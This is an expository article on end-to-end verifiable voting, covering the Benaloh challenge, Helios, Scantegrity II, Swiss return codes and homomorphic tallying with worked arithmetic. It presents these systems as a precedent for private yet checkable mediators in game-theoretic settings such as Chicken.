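# End-to-end verifiable voting as a precedent for private yet checkable mediation

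## What must a mediator prove, and what must it keep secret?

End-to-end verifiable voting is a family of election methods that let each voter check their own ballot and let anyone check the count, without revealing how anyone voted. The checks do not depend on trust in officials or their software. In game theory, a mediator is a third party that may collect private reports from several parties and sends each of them a private recommendation. In both elections and mediation, the records that would most easily prove honest conduct have to stay secret. Election researchers have built systems to deal with this problem and run them in real elections. That makes voting a natural precedent for mediators that are both private and checkable, including AI systems that mediate between AI agents.

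### A mediator in the game of Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (keep going) or yield (swerve). Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, give the game these payoffs, player 1's first:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, the game has three Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. In two of them, one player dares and the other yields. In the third, each player yields with probability 2/3. They then earn 14/3 (about 4.67) each on average and crash one time in nine.

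A mediator now announces that it will draw one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and tell each player only that player's own action. If player 1 hears "yield", two equally likely outcomes remain, so player 2 has heard "yield" or "dare" with probability 1/2 each. Assuming player 2 obeys, yielding brings player 1 an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and daring brings (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so player 1 does better to obey. If player 1 hears "dare", player 2 must have heard "yield". Assuming again that player 2 obeys, daring brings player 1 7 and yielding brings 6, so player 1 still does better to obey. The same holds for player 2. When both obey, each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, more than the 4.67 they could get alone.

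Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, retell his original example, a slightly larger game with the same four payoffs in its corners. The mediator's draw is a correlated equilibrium: a joint distribution over actions such that each party, told only its own action, does best to follow it if the others do. Write $p$ for the distribution, $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff and $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's actions. Then for every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

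$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\,u_i(b_i,a_{-i}).$$

For the message "yield" in Chicken, the left side is (6 + 2)/3 and the right side (7 + 0)/3.

The arrangement collapses if the mediator publishes the whole draw. After (6, 6), each player knows that the other is about to yield, and each would rather dare and take 7. If both act on that, they crash. The two lopsided outcomes survive publication, because they are Nash equilibria already, but tossing a public coin between them gives each player only 4.5. In fact no public lottery over the game's Nash equilibria gives both players more than 14/3 each, and they can reach that figure without any mediator. So a mediator that treats the players equally earns its keep here only by what it leaves unsaid. (Hubáček and Yeo do publish the draw, and hold the players to it with deposits.)

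Laboratory subjects behave roughly as the theory predicts, but they often deviate from it. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010), subjects played a Chicken game with slightly different payoffs and received advice from the same three-outcome rule. They followed 73% of it. Another announced rule told both players to yield 80% of the time. Obedience to it would have earned everyone more, but a player who was told to yield and expected the other to obey did better to dare. Subjects followed 60% of that advice, about the same as the 58% they would have matched by chance if they had played without advice. In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024), the payoffs were chosen so that ignoring either message would lose subjects the same amount on average. They followed 65% of the advice to dare and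 75% of the advice to yield. The announced odds therefore matter to people, but people often disobey even when a disinterested experimenter makes the draw, and they would presumably disobey more if they doubted the mediator's honesty.

### Two duties that pull against each other

In the example, a mediator must follow its recommendation rule, which is the announced, possibly random procedure for turning reports into recommendations. It must also keep each party's information and advice secret from the others.

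A player cannot easily tell whether the mediator has followed the rule. Suppose player 2 bribes the mediator to tell player 1 to yield and player 2 to dare, whatever the draw. Player 1 now gets 2 instead of the average of 5 under the honest rule, but sees only the word "yield", which an honest mediator would send two times in three. Even if player 1 suspects the bribe, yielding is still the best move, because daring would cause a crash. A victim who plays often enough will notice, since ten "yields" in a row would happen less than 2% of the time under the honest rule. If the mediator changes the odds only slightly, noticing will take much longer.

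Auction theorists have studied this kind of cheating. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a seller who receives bids of 100 and 60 can tell the winner that the runner-up bid 99. The winner never sees the other bid, so they cannot detect the lie. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) models an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately and may break the rules whenever no single bidder would detect it. An auction is credible if such an auctioneer still prefers to follow the rules. Among the revenue-maximising auctions the paper studies in which only winners pay, the first-price auction is the only credible one with a single round of bids. The winner pays their own bid and so knows what they owe. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) adds a secret deal between the seller and one bidder, in which every other bidder still sees something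 that honest play could have produced. The bribed mediator in Chicken makes the same kind of deal. It has no equivalent of the first-price auction, because each recommendation depends on a draw that the player must not see.

A mediator must keep the players' reports secret as well as its recommendations. The Chicken players had nothing to report, but in most disputes each side knows something the other does not, such as its costs or its strength. Forges and Ray describe the general case, a communication equilibrium, in which every player does best to report sincerely to the mediator and then obey its recommendation. Confidentiality often makes it safe to report sincerely. In a model by the economist Roger Myerson, a mediator with no money, power or inside knowledge can make peace more likely between two hostile parties, because each can admit its true strength to the mediator without the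 other side learning it.

A trusted person may fail at this too. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) describes how Goethe tried to find out what a publisher would pay for one of his poems. He set a secret minimum price and left it with his lawyer, who was to compare it with the publisher's bid. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

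If the parties trust the mediator, its duties to prove its honesty and to keep secrets do not conflict, because they believe it followed the rule without seeing evidence. If they do not trust it, the obvious way for it to prove its honesty is to publish the reports, the random draw and the recommendations, but that destroys the secrecy the arrangement depends on. If it publishes nothing, the secrets are safe, but the parties have only its word that it followed the rule.

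Publishing afterwards solves part of the problem. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, the screen showed each subject the other player's recommendation at the end of every round, which did no harm because both had already moved. But one published draw is very weak evidence of the odds behind it. Late publication also doesn't help a party that wants a trade secret in its report kept after the game. Canetti and colleagues set a more useful standard, under which nobody should learn anything they would not have learned from a trustworthy mediator. Even that allows some leakage. A Chicken player who hears "dare" can work out what the other heard, and no technique can prevent this because the player can infer it from the advice itself.

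### The secret ballot as the same problem

In an election, votes take the place of the reports that parties give a mediator, and the result takes the place of the mediator's recommendations. Voters hand over private information, officials apply an announced rule to it, and the losers in particular need a reason to accept the outcome. Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) assume in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* that nobody with a stake in the result can simply trust voters, officials or machines to be honest. An election therefore has to produce evidence that the result is correct, and the secret ballot means this evidence can't reveal how individuals voted.

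The modern secret ballot dates from the Australian colonies in 1856. Before then, parties could print their own ballot papers, and onlookers could tell how someone was voting from the paper's size and style. The colonies made the papers identical. Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, define ballot secrecy as the property that a voter's vote is not revealed to anyone, including the election's organisers. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a unanimous result reveals every vote. The usual formal definition therefore compares two elections. In the first, Alice votes for the left-hand candidate and Bob for the right-hand one; in the second, they swap votes. Ballots are secret if an observer cannot tell the two elections apart. This definition allows the result itself to reveal information about the votes, just as the advice in Chicken may reveal information. Election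 law usually sets a stronger requirement, that voters be unable to prove their votes to a buyer even if they want to.

How can anyone check such an election? Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-end verifiability*, approach the answer through designs that fail. Officials could post every voter's name beside their vote. Each voter could check one line and anybody could add up the column, but there would be no privacy at all. Officials could replace the names with pseudonyms, but a bully can demand to know a voter's pseudonym, and dishonest officials can give the same one to two voters who are likely to vote alike. Both voters then find "their" vote on the list, and the officials have a line to spare. The design that works posts each voter's name beside an encrypted vote. It then needs three checks:

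- Cast as intended: the encrypted or coded ballot contains the vote that the voter chose.
- Recorded as cast: the ballot that the voter submitted appears unaltered on the public record.
- Tallied as recorded: the announced result follows from the ballots on the public record.

The voter must make the cast-as-intended check, usually while voting. Voters can look up their own ballots on the record later, or ask someone to do it for them, and anyone can check the tally. These three checks alone do not stop officials from inventing ballots for people who never voted, so Bernhard and colleagues add that observers should be able to check the list of who voted.

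A party to mediation would want to check much the same things as a voter would: that its report was submitted as it intended, that nobody altered it afterwards, and that the recommendations follow from the reports by the announced rule. The analogy is weakest for the last check, because an election has one public result, while a mediator sends out several recommendations and each party may see only its own.

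### The cryptographic tools

Verifiable elections rest on a handful of tools, and most of them would serve a mediator as well.

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Keeler and Smyth give an example small enough to follow by hand, in which every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The private key is 6, and the public key is 5⁶, which leaves 8. To encrypt a vote for candidate 2, the voter's device picks a random number, say 3, and posts two values: 5³, which leaves 10, and 5² × 8³, which leaves 12. The key holder raises the 10 to the power of the private key and gets 6. Dividing 12 by 6 gives 2, which is what 5² leaves, so the vote was for candidate 2. If the device had picked 5 as its random number, the same vote would have appeared as the pair 20 and 9. Without the random number,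 anyone could encrypt each candidate's number and look for a match. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from such a public key on an ordinary computer.

The encrypted ballots go on a bulletin board, a public record that allows entries to be added but not removed and should look the same to every reader. If officials can show each voter a different board, they can leave some ballots out of the official count even though every voter finds their own ballot posted.

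A commitment is a published value that fixes a message but hides it until its author opens the commitment. Canetti and colleagues build one from the same kind of arithmetic. In a small example that keeps only remainders after division by 23, a power of 2 stands for "no" and a power of 3 for "yes". To commit to "no", the author picks a secret exponent, say 5, and publishes the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9. But 3² is also 9, so nobody can tell from the published number which answer was chosen. To open the commitment, the author reveals the exponent 5. To claim "yes" instead, the author would also need to find the exponent 2. That is easy here but infeasible with very large numbers, provided that the two bases were picked by chance and not by the author. A commitment stops a mediator from changing its draw later, but it does not make the draw fair, because a bribed mediator can commit to the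 bribed outcome.

A mediator can prove that kind of claim with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Keeler and Smyth illustrate the idea with a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who doubts that the balls differ. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour you would be guessing, and the chance of twenty correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers the friend is convinced, but still doesn't know which ball is red. Election officials can use the same kind of proof to show that a decrypted total is right without opening any single ballot. A standard technique replaces the friend's unpredictable choices with the output of a scrambling function, so that the proof becomes a file that anyone can check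 at any time. Canetti and colleagues note that, in practice, such a proof is limited to one precisely worded claim, and in many applications nobody is sure what the claim should be. The claim is easy to word for the Chicken mediator, which has three outcomes and fixed odds.

Secrecy depends on who holds the private key, because anyone who holds all of it can read every vote. Election designers therefore divide the key among trustees. With threshold decryption, a set number of trustees, such as three out of five, must cooperate to decrypt anything. Two corrupt trustees then learn nothing, and the five can generate the key jointly so that no one ever has all of it. Three corrupt trustees could read every ballot, quite possibly without leaving a trace. They still could not get a false total accepted, because the proofs on the bulletin board do not rely on the trustees' honesty.

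These tools work on ballots that are already encrypted. Voters can't encrypt their ballots in their heads, so a machine does it, and the machine might encrypt a name the voter didn't choose. That ballot would still be valid and have a valid proof, so it would pass every later check.

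## How can a voter check that a machine recorded the intended vote?

A voter who looks at their own encrypted ballot sees only numbers. In the small example above, a vote for candidate 2 was encrypted as the pair 10 and 12. If the machine had encrypted a vote for candidate 3 with the same random number, the pair would have been 10 and 14, and the voter could not have told from those numbers that the vote was wrong. Encrypted ballots have to be unreadable even to the voters who cast them, because a voter who could read their own ballot off the bulletin board could read everyone else's too.

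Voters can't rely on the machine's screen, because anyone who can reprogram the machine to encrypt "3" can also make the screen show "2". If the trustees decrypted the ballot and told the voter what it contained, they would know the vote. If the machine printed the random number it used, the voter could redo the encryption on another computer, but could also give the number to a vote buyer as proof. Benaloh (2007), in *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing*, objects to having voters encrypt their votes on their own computers, because those computers may carry viruses and the voters would again be open to coercion. Ali and Murray (2016), in *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems*, trace Germany's return from electronic voting to paper to a 2009 ruling of its Federal Constitutional Court, which rested largely on the fact that voters could not tell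 what the machines were doing.

### The Benaloh challenge

Benaloh's solution lets voters demand the random number used to encrypt a ballot, but only if that ballot will not be counted. The machine must commit to an encrypted ballot before the voter says whether to cast it or open it.

Helios, a voting system released in 2008 for clubs, student governments and online groups, runs this challenge in an ordinary web browser. Adida, in *Helios*, gives the steps:

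1. The voter opens the voting page without logging in and fills in the ballot.
2. The browser encrypts the choices and displays a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the encrypted ballot. Any later change to the ballot would change the fingerprint.
3. The voter decides whether to audit this ballot or cast it.
4. If the voter audits, the browser reveals the random number. The voter redoes the encryption with a separate program and compares fingerprints. Helios throws the opened ballot away and encrypts the choices again with a new random number, which takes the voter back to step 2.
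5. If the voter casts, the browser erases the choices and the random number, and only now asks the voter to log in. The server records the encrypted ballot and emails the voter its fingerprint.

Suppose the voter chose candidate 2, but a corrupt page encrypted a vote for candidate 3 as the pair 10 and 14 and showed that pair's fingerprint. If the voter audits the ballot, the page can present the pair as a vote for candidate 2. It then has to give 3 as the random number, because no other exponent from 0 to 21 turns 5 into 10. But a vote for candidate 2 with that number gives 10 and 12, not 10 and 14, so anyone can see the mismatch. The page can also correctly open the ballot as a vote for candidate 3. The voter will then see the wrong name but can't prove that they didn't click on it, so they need to repeat the test in front of witnesses.

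Helios discards opened ballots because the random number proves what is in them. (Adida added a "Coerce Me!" button that emails the voter this proof and still lets them cast the ballot, to show that online voting is open to coercion anyway.) Voters therefore never check the ballot they finally cast. Their audits test the machine, and the results are evidence about the cast ballot only if the machine couldn't tell which ballots the voter would open. This is also why Helios puts the login last, so that anyone can test the page, including people with no right to vote, and an attacker finds it harder to single out victims.

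In a polling station, the order of events also matters because a coercer could use the printed code to test whether a voter obeyed. The coercer could tell the voter to fill in the coercer's choice, then cast the ballot if the code is odd and open it if the code is even. A voter who secretly fills in their own choice and gets an even code has to open a ballot with the wrong name on it. They could make a second ballot with the coercer's choice and swap the two, but that works only if the second code is also even. Benaloh puts the risk of exposure at one in four. His machine therefore prints the code behind a screen, where the voter can't read it until they have chosen between casting and opening.

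### How many challenges are enough?

If voters challenge a share $c$ of all ballots at random and the machine alters $m$ ballots, each altered ballot escapes with probability $1-c$. The chance that voters open at least one of them is

$$1-(1-c)^m.$$

If 2% of ballots are challenged, a machine that alters 10 ballots has about an 18% chance of being caught. The chance rises to about 87% for 100 altered ballots and passes 95% at 149.

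The formula does not include the size of the electorate, so challenges protect large elections better than small ones. Benaloh estimates that if voters check only 1% of ballots, a machine could hardly alter more than a few hundred unnoticed, and a few hundred votes will almost never decide an election with 100 million voters. In a club election won by 20 votes, however, an attacker could reverse the result by switching 11 votes. If members challenged 2% of ballots, the attacker would escape detection four times in five. Members would have to challenge about a quarter of all ballots to catch the attacker more than 95% of the time.

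Other designs check every ballot. In Votegrity, an early system that Ali and Murray describe, the machine prints the vote across two strips of paper. The strips show the candidate's name when overlaid, but each looks like random dots on its own. The voter picks one strip to keep, and the machine shreds the other. Benaloh says designs of this kind catch an altered ballot half the time, and another scheme, MarkPledge, catches one well over 99% of the time. He still prefers his own scheme of occasional challenges, because the stronger schemes make every voter do extra work, while his lets uninterested voters vote as they always have.

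Under the formula, a challenge also succeeds only if somebody finishes it. To finish one in the original Helios, the voter had to save a file and run a separate program on it. A later section covers how many people carry out such checks.

### When the machine can guess who will check

The percentages above hold only if challenges are unpredictable. If half the voters never challenge and the machine can identify them, it can alter their ballots without risk, even though the overall rate may still be 2%. Benaloh therefore keeps the machine offline and gives it no information about who is voting. But voters carry a card from the poll worker to the machine so that it shows them the right ballot, and a crooked poll worker could give specially marked cards to people who look unlikely to check. Benaloh thinks a large-scale attack of this kind would need too many accomplices, and every marked card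 would be evidence against them.

Hiding a test from a home computer is much harder, since only one or two people use it and it may hold data that reveals their politics. If a lifelong socialist fills in a ballot for the conservatives, corrupt software can treat it as a test and encrypt it correctly. Putting the login last doesn't help much because, as Adida concedes, a corrupt page could ask for it first or recognise visitors by their internet address. A convincing test ballot has to resemble the voter's real one, but then anyone who sees it opened can guess the real vote. A company testing the software that encrypts its report to a mediator would have the same problem, because a test realistic enough to escape detection would reveal what the company wants to hide.

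Voters' habits can also help a corrupt machine avoid detection. If people usually open one ballot and cast the next, the machine should alter the second. Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague modelled this as a game between a voter and a corrupt device. In each round, the device encrypts the ballot truthfully or falsely, and the voter either casts or opens it. The game ends when the voter casts a ballot or catches the device cheating. Culnane and Teague concluded that election officials have no sensible advice to give voters. Jamroga disputes that conclusion in *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge*, using the same model.

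A voter who always opens the same number of ballots is an easy target. Tossing a coin each time, fair or weighted, sounds safer, but Culnane and Teague argue that no such rule can be part of a Nash equilibrium. The device gains nothing by waiting, because the voter may cast a good ballot in the meantime. So if cheating pays at all, it pays best in the first round, and a voter who expects that should always open the first ballot instead of tossing a coin. If the voter opens ballots so often that cheating doesn't pay, they have no reason to keep opening them. (The argument fails at exactly one rate, where the device does equally well by cheating and by not cheating. To find that rate the voter would have to know what the attacker stands to gain and lose.)

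Jamroga shows that an equilibrium exists even if officials cap the number of rounds, contrary to another claim by Culnane and Teague. He works through a case in which each voter may open at most one ballot. The voter gets 2 for a correct vote and −3 for an altered one, and loses 1 for an audit. The attacker gets 1 for an altered vote and −4 for getting caught. In equilibrium, the voter casts the first ballot at once with probability 5/6, and the device alters the first ballot with probability 3/4 and otherwise waits for the second. The voter's strategy is simple enough to follow, but it yields an average of 2 × 1/4 − 3 × 3/4 = −1.75, so the voter would do better not to vote.

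Jamroga proposes dropping Nash equilibrium because attackers can study voters' habits but voters can't study the attacker's. Under this approach, voters commit to a fixed audit rate, and the attacker responds to it. Suppose voters audit the first ballot one time in five. Altering the first ballot then gives the attacker an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, while waiting for the second gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the attacker waits. The voter then averages 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Jamroga advises officials to allow each voter one audit, and voters to use it at a fixed, fairly low rate.

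This is better for the voter than −1.75, but the device still alters the vote of everyone who has used up their audit, a fifth of the electorate, and is never caught. If the attacker's penalty for getting caught were 99 instead of 4, an audit rate just above 1 in 101 would be enough to protect the first ballot, and the attacker would steal only about 1% of the votes, though that can still decide a close election. The device can cheat safely because the cap on audits reveals when a voter has none left. Benaloh sets no cap and lets observers open ballots all day, so the device can never rule out another audit. Jamroga acknowledges that the model has only one voter and one device, and leaves an attacker who faces many voters to future work.

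*Audit-or-Cast* (Rojjha, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) applies the challenge to the officials who receive the votes. The voter's device splits the vote into random-looking shares that add up to the vote, and sends each of several talliers a commitment to one share. Each tallier blinds its commitment by mixing in a secret random number and posts the result on the bulletin board. The voter then either asks for an audit or casts the vote. In an audit, the talliers send their secret numbers to the device, which removes the blinding and checks that the results match the original commitments. The talliers then discard the submission. If the voter casts, the talliers keep their numbers secret. As long as one tallier is honest, the voter then can't show a vote buyer that the data on their device matches the board, even by handing over all of it.

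If a voter tosses a fair coin to decide whether to audit or cast each submission, a tallier that tampers only with the first one succeeds half the time. Rojjha and colleagues therefore overstate the protection for a single voter when they state that each audit catches a cheating tallier with probability 1/2, so that $k$ audits leave it a chance of only $2^{-k}$. The chance does shrink exponentially across voters, since tampering with ten of them would go unnoticed about once in a thousand tries. This protection would require voters to discard, on average, one submission for every vote they cast.

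A more serious problem is that the audit compares what the talliers posted with what the voter's device sent. If the device committed to the wrong candidate, every audit will still pass. Rojjha and colleagues say that their protocol needs no trusted device, but the audit they specify does not test how the device encoded the vote. The voter would still need a check like the one in Helios.

### Scantegrity II: codes in invisible ink

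Voters who mark paper don't need a machine to encrypt anything. *Scantegrity II* (Chaum, Carback and colleagues, 2009) describes in full a system of the same name, which adds secret codes to paper ballots that a scanner reads.

Before the election, the trustees use a trusted computer to generate a random code for every candidate on every ballot. Two ballots might look like this:

| Ballot | Code for Ada | Code for Ben |
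| --- | --- | --- |
| 0001 | 7K3 | M2X |
| 0002 | Q9T | 7K3 |

The trustees publish commitments that fix which code belongs to which candidate, and a printer puts each code in invisible ink inside that candidate's oval. When the voter fills in an oval with a special pen, the background darkens at once and leaves the code readable. After a few minutes the code darkens too, and the paper looks like any other marked ballot. Voters who want to check can copy the code onto a detachable slip before handing in the ballot for scanning. A poll worker then uses another pen to reveal the serial numbers on the slip.

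After the polls close, the voter enters their ballot's serial number on the election website, which shows the code for the oval the scanner recorded, but not the candidate's name. Suppose the voter with ballot 0002 marked Ben and saw the code 7K3. If the scanner's software recorded a vote for Ada, the website would have to show Ada's code, Q9T, and the voter would notice. It can't show 7K3 and still count the vote for Ada, because the commitments tie 7K3 on that ballot to Ben.

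A dishonest printer could get around this by printing Q9T in Ben's oval. The voter would mark Ben, see Q9T and find it online, while the vote went to Ada. To guard against this, voters and observers pick unused ballots at random, fill in every oval and keep the codes. After the election, the trustees open the commitments for those ballots so that anyone can compare the printed codes with the official ones. Nobody may cast an audited ballot.

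The odds work much as they do for the Benaloh challenge. Carback, Chaum and colleagues report in *Scantegrity II Municipal Election at Takoma Park* that an auditor opened about fifty ballots when the Maryland town used the system in 2009. If someone had misprinted 100 of the town's roughly 3,400 ballots, fifty random picks would have had about a 78% chance of including at least one of them. These audits avoid the guessing problem because the ballots are printed before anyone decides which to open. They also reveal nothing about the auditor's politics, since the auditor marks every candidate.

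The trustees still have to show that they turned the codes into the right totals. Before the election they prepare several independent copies of the lists of codes and candidates, shuffle them and commit to the shuffles. After the election they publish the voters' marks for each copy in an intermediate shuffled order. One link connects this order back to the codes, and another connects it forward to the candidates. A public coin toss for each copy decides which link the trustees open, because opening both would reveal the votes. Opening one link catches a false count half the time, so with twenty copies a false count would go undetected about one time in a million.

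The code doesn't reveal the vote to anyone who lacks the table. In the example, 7K3 stands for Ada on one ballot and for Ben on the other. A vote buyer who sees 7K3 on the voter's slip and again on the website learns that the slip is genuine, but not whom the voter chose. Only a set number of trustees acting together can rebuild the table. But the printer also sees it, and so would anyone who read the hidden codes before the election. Chaum and colleagues therefore have to assume that officials guard the printed ballots closely until election day.

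Invisible ink also helps settle disputes. Voters see only the codes for the ovals they marked, so someone who wanted to make a false claim of fraud would have to guess another valid code on the same ballot. With the three-digit codes used in Takoma Park, a guess should match any particular code about once in a thousand tries. A voter who can name a valid code that the website doesn't show therefore has evidence, unlike a Helios voter who sees the wrong name. The codes give less protection to voters who leave a contest blank, because an insider with access to the ballot could fill in an oval later. Chaum and colleagues would prefer to make such voters mark "none of the above".

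### Return codes in Swiss internet voting

Swiss internet voting also relies on secret codes, but the voter receives them before voting. In the procedure that Haenni, Koenig and Locher describe in *Private Internet Voting on Untrusted Voting Devices*, the electoral office posts each voter a sheet with a short code for every option. The voter makes a choice on a computer, which encrypts it and sends it to the election servers. The servers work out the code for the vote they received and send it back, and the voter compares it with the sheet. If the codes match, the voter confirms the vote and receives a second code, which shows that the confirmation arrived. If they don't, the voter is supposed to vote on paper instead.

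In an example from Haenni and colleagues, the code for "yes" is 3D7A and the code for "no" is 917B. If the voter chooses "no" and an infected computer sends "yes", the servers return 3D7A. To hide the switch, the computer would have to display 917B, which it has not received. The codes appear to be four hexadecimal digits, so a guess would succeed about once in 65,000 tries. Comparing the displayed code with the expected one checks both that the computer encrypted the right vote and that the servers received it. The voter checks the vote that will count, not a discarded one, so predicting who will run tests does not help a corrupt computer, though identifying voters who never check their codes still would.

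The printers and the postal service have to keep the codes secret. Someone who copied the sheet and also controlled the voter's computer could change the vote and still display the expected code. The computer also has access to the vote and to the random number that would prove it to others. Haenni and colleagues describe Swiss law as very strict about verifiability but quite lax about protecting the vote's secrecy from the computer. They propose printing a separate card for each option, with a QR code on the back. The voter scans the chosen card with a phone, which passes on the data but cannot determine which option it represents. This version still relies on the printers, the postal service and at least one honest election authority.

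| | Benaloh challenge | Scantegrity II | Swiss return codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the voter does | Opens a ballot now and then and redoes the encryption with other software | Copies a code and looks it up online; some people also open unused ballots | Compares a code on the screen with one on paper, then confirms |
| What the voter must trust for a correct vote | That enough people challenge, and that the machine can't predict who | That enough people look up codes and open unused ballots | That nobody leaks the printed codes to an attacker |
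| What the voter must trust for secrecy | The machine that encrypts the vote | The printer, and that too few trustees conspire | The voter's own computer, and the printer |

Return codes require the least skill from voters, but voters cannot check whether a printer has leaked the codes. Scantegrity II lets people test whether the printer printed the right codes, but not whether it kept them secret. The Benaloh challenge needs no secret printing, but it is the hardest for people to carry out.

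The methods also differ in the kinds of answers they can handle. Scantegrity II and return codes need a separate code for every possible answer, which is practical for a short list of candidates. A report to a mediator might be a cost estimate or several pages of text, which could vary in too many ways to print a code for each version. The Benaloh challenge has no such limit, because the machine encrypts whatever the user enters and the checker repeats the encryption.

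## How can anyone check the count without opening a single ballot?

When the polls close, the bulletin board lists each voter's name beside an encrypted ballot. To count the ballots without revealing who cast which vote, the trustees can either combine the encrypted ballots and decrypt only the total, or decrypt each ballot after somebody has removed the names and shuffled the ballots.

Helios originally shuffled the ballots, but version 2.0 combined them. The Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium used version 2.0 to elect its president in March 2009. *Electing a University President using Open-Audit Voting*, by Adida, de Marneffe and colleagues, describes that election. Almost 4,000 people voted in each round, and the leader fell two votes short of winning outright in the first, so a tiny error in the count could have mattered.

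### Creating a key that nobody holds

Each trustee generates a private key and publishes the matching public key. Multiplying the public keys gives the public key for the election. The small arithmetic used earlier keeps only remainders after division by 23. One trustee picks 2 as a private key and publishes the remainder of 5², which is 2. The other picks 4 and publishes the remainder of 5⁴, which is 4. The product is 8, the public key from the earlier example. Its private key is 2 + 4 = 6, which neither trustee has.

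The trustees must also prove that they know their own private keys. Otherwise, the last trustee to publish a public key could gain the power to decrypt everything alone. After seeing the first trustee publish 2, this trustee could pick 6 as the private key for the whole election, work out that the joint public key must then be 8, and publish 8 ÷ 2 = 4.

The Louvain trustees came from groups such as students and administrative staff, and from the outside experts on the election commission. Many could not tell whether a computer was generating a random key or secretly keeping a copy. The organisers therefore removed the hard disks from several laptops, disabled the wireless cards, started the machines from CDs and destroyed the CDs afterwards. Adida and colleagues concede that the trustees still had to trust the commission a great deal.

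Every Louvain trustee had to take part in the decryption, so a notary kept backup copies of the keys. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, which also votes with Helios, had to void its 2025 election after one of its three trustees lost a key, as Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association has since switched to letting any two of the three decrypt. *Simple Verifiable Elections* (Benaloh, 2006) suggests thresholds as high as 90 of 100, but warns against setting them so high that a few discontented trustees could block the result.

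Helios then publishes a fingerprint of the public key, the questions and the permitted answers. Each voter's browser recomputes the fingerprint and displays it, so a voter who compares it with the published one will notice if the server sent them a different key or ballot.

### Adding up encrypted votes

Suppose four people vote on a yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. As in the earlier example, a voter's device encrypts a vote $v$ by picking a random number $r$ and posting the remainders of $5^r$ and $5^v \times 8^r$. Cryptographers call this exponential ElGamal because the vote is in the exponent.

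| Voter | Vote (secret) | Random number (secret) | Posted pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 1 | 3 | 10, 7 |
| Bob | 0 | 5 | 20, 16 |
| Cara | 1 | 2 | 2, 21 |
| Dan | 1 | 4 | 4, 10 |
| Combined | 3 | 14 | 13, 14 |

Anyone can produce the combined pair from the board. The first values multiply to 10 × 20 × 2 × 4 = 1,600, which leaves 13, and the second values multiply to 23,520, which leaves 14. The combined pair is an encryption of the total because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. For a general base $g$ and public key $h$,

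$$(g^{r_1},\, g^{v_1}h^{r_1}) \cdot (g^{r_2},\, g^{v_2}h^{r_2}) = (g^{r_1+r_2},\, g^{v_1+v_2}h^{r_1+r_2}).$$

To decrypt the total, each trustee raises the 13 to the power of their private key. The trustee with key 2 gets 8, and the one with key 4 gets 18. These multiply to 144, which leaves 6. Dividing 14 by 6 gives 10, since 6 × 10 = 60 leaves 14. 5³ also leaves 10, so three people voted yes, and nobody has decrypted a single ballot to find that out. In a real election, the trustees find the total by trying 5⁰, 5¹, 5² and so on, which is quick because the total can't exceed the number of voters.

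This is a homomorphic tally. With several candidates, the device posts a separate pair for each one, and observers multiply the pairs candidate by candidate. The method also handles weighted votes, because raising both values in a ballot to the third power makes it count three times. Louvain needed this because its votes carried different weights for different categories of voter, and the university wanted to keep each category's result secret.

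### Why every ballot needs a proof

Dan could cheat by encrypting 100 instead of 1. Among four voters, a total of 102 would look absurd, but among 4,000, an extra 99 votes might well go unnoticed. (In the small example, exponents wrap around to 0 at 22, so 100 would count as 12. Real systems wrap around at a number so large that 100 counts as 100.) Dan could also use the wrap-around to take a vote away from a rival by encrypting 21, which counts as −1 in the small example.

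Dan's device must therefore prove that each pair contains 0 or 1 without revealing which. This proof builds on a simpler one, which the trustees use to show that they decrypted correctly. The trustee with private key 2 has published 2 as a public key and has turned the combined 13 into 8. They need to show that the same secret exponent turns 5 into 2 and 13 into 8. Adida uses a method by David Chaum and Torben Pedersen:

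1. The trustee picks a random number, say 7, and publishes the remainders of 5⁷ and 13⁷, which are 17 and 9.
2. A checker replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The trustee answers with 7 + 3 × 2 = 13.
4. The checker tests whether 5¹³ matches 17 × 2³ (both leave 21) and whether 13¹³ matches 9 × 8³ (both leave 8).

The answer doesn't reveal the key, because the checker doesn't know the 7. In a system of realistic size, a trustee who published a wrong result could answer at most one of an astronomical number of possible challenges. But the trustee must publish the first values before learning the challenge. Someone who knew the challenge would be 3 could pick any answer and work backwards to first values that fit it, without knowing the key. The Benaloh challenge depends on the same order.

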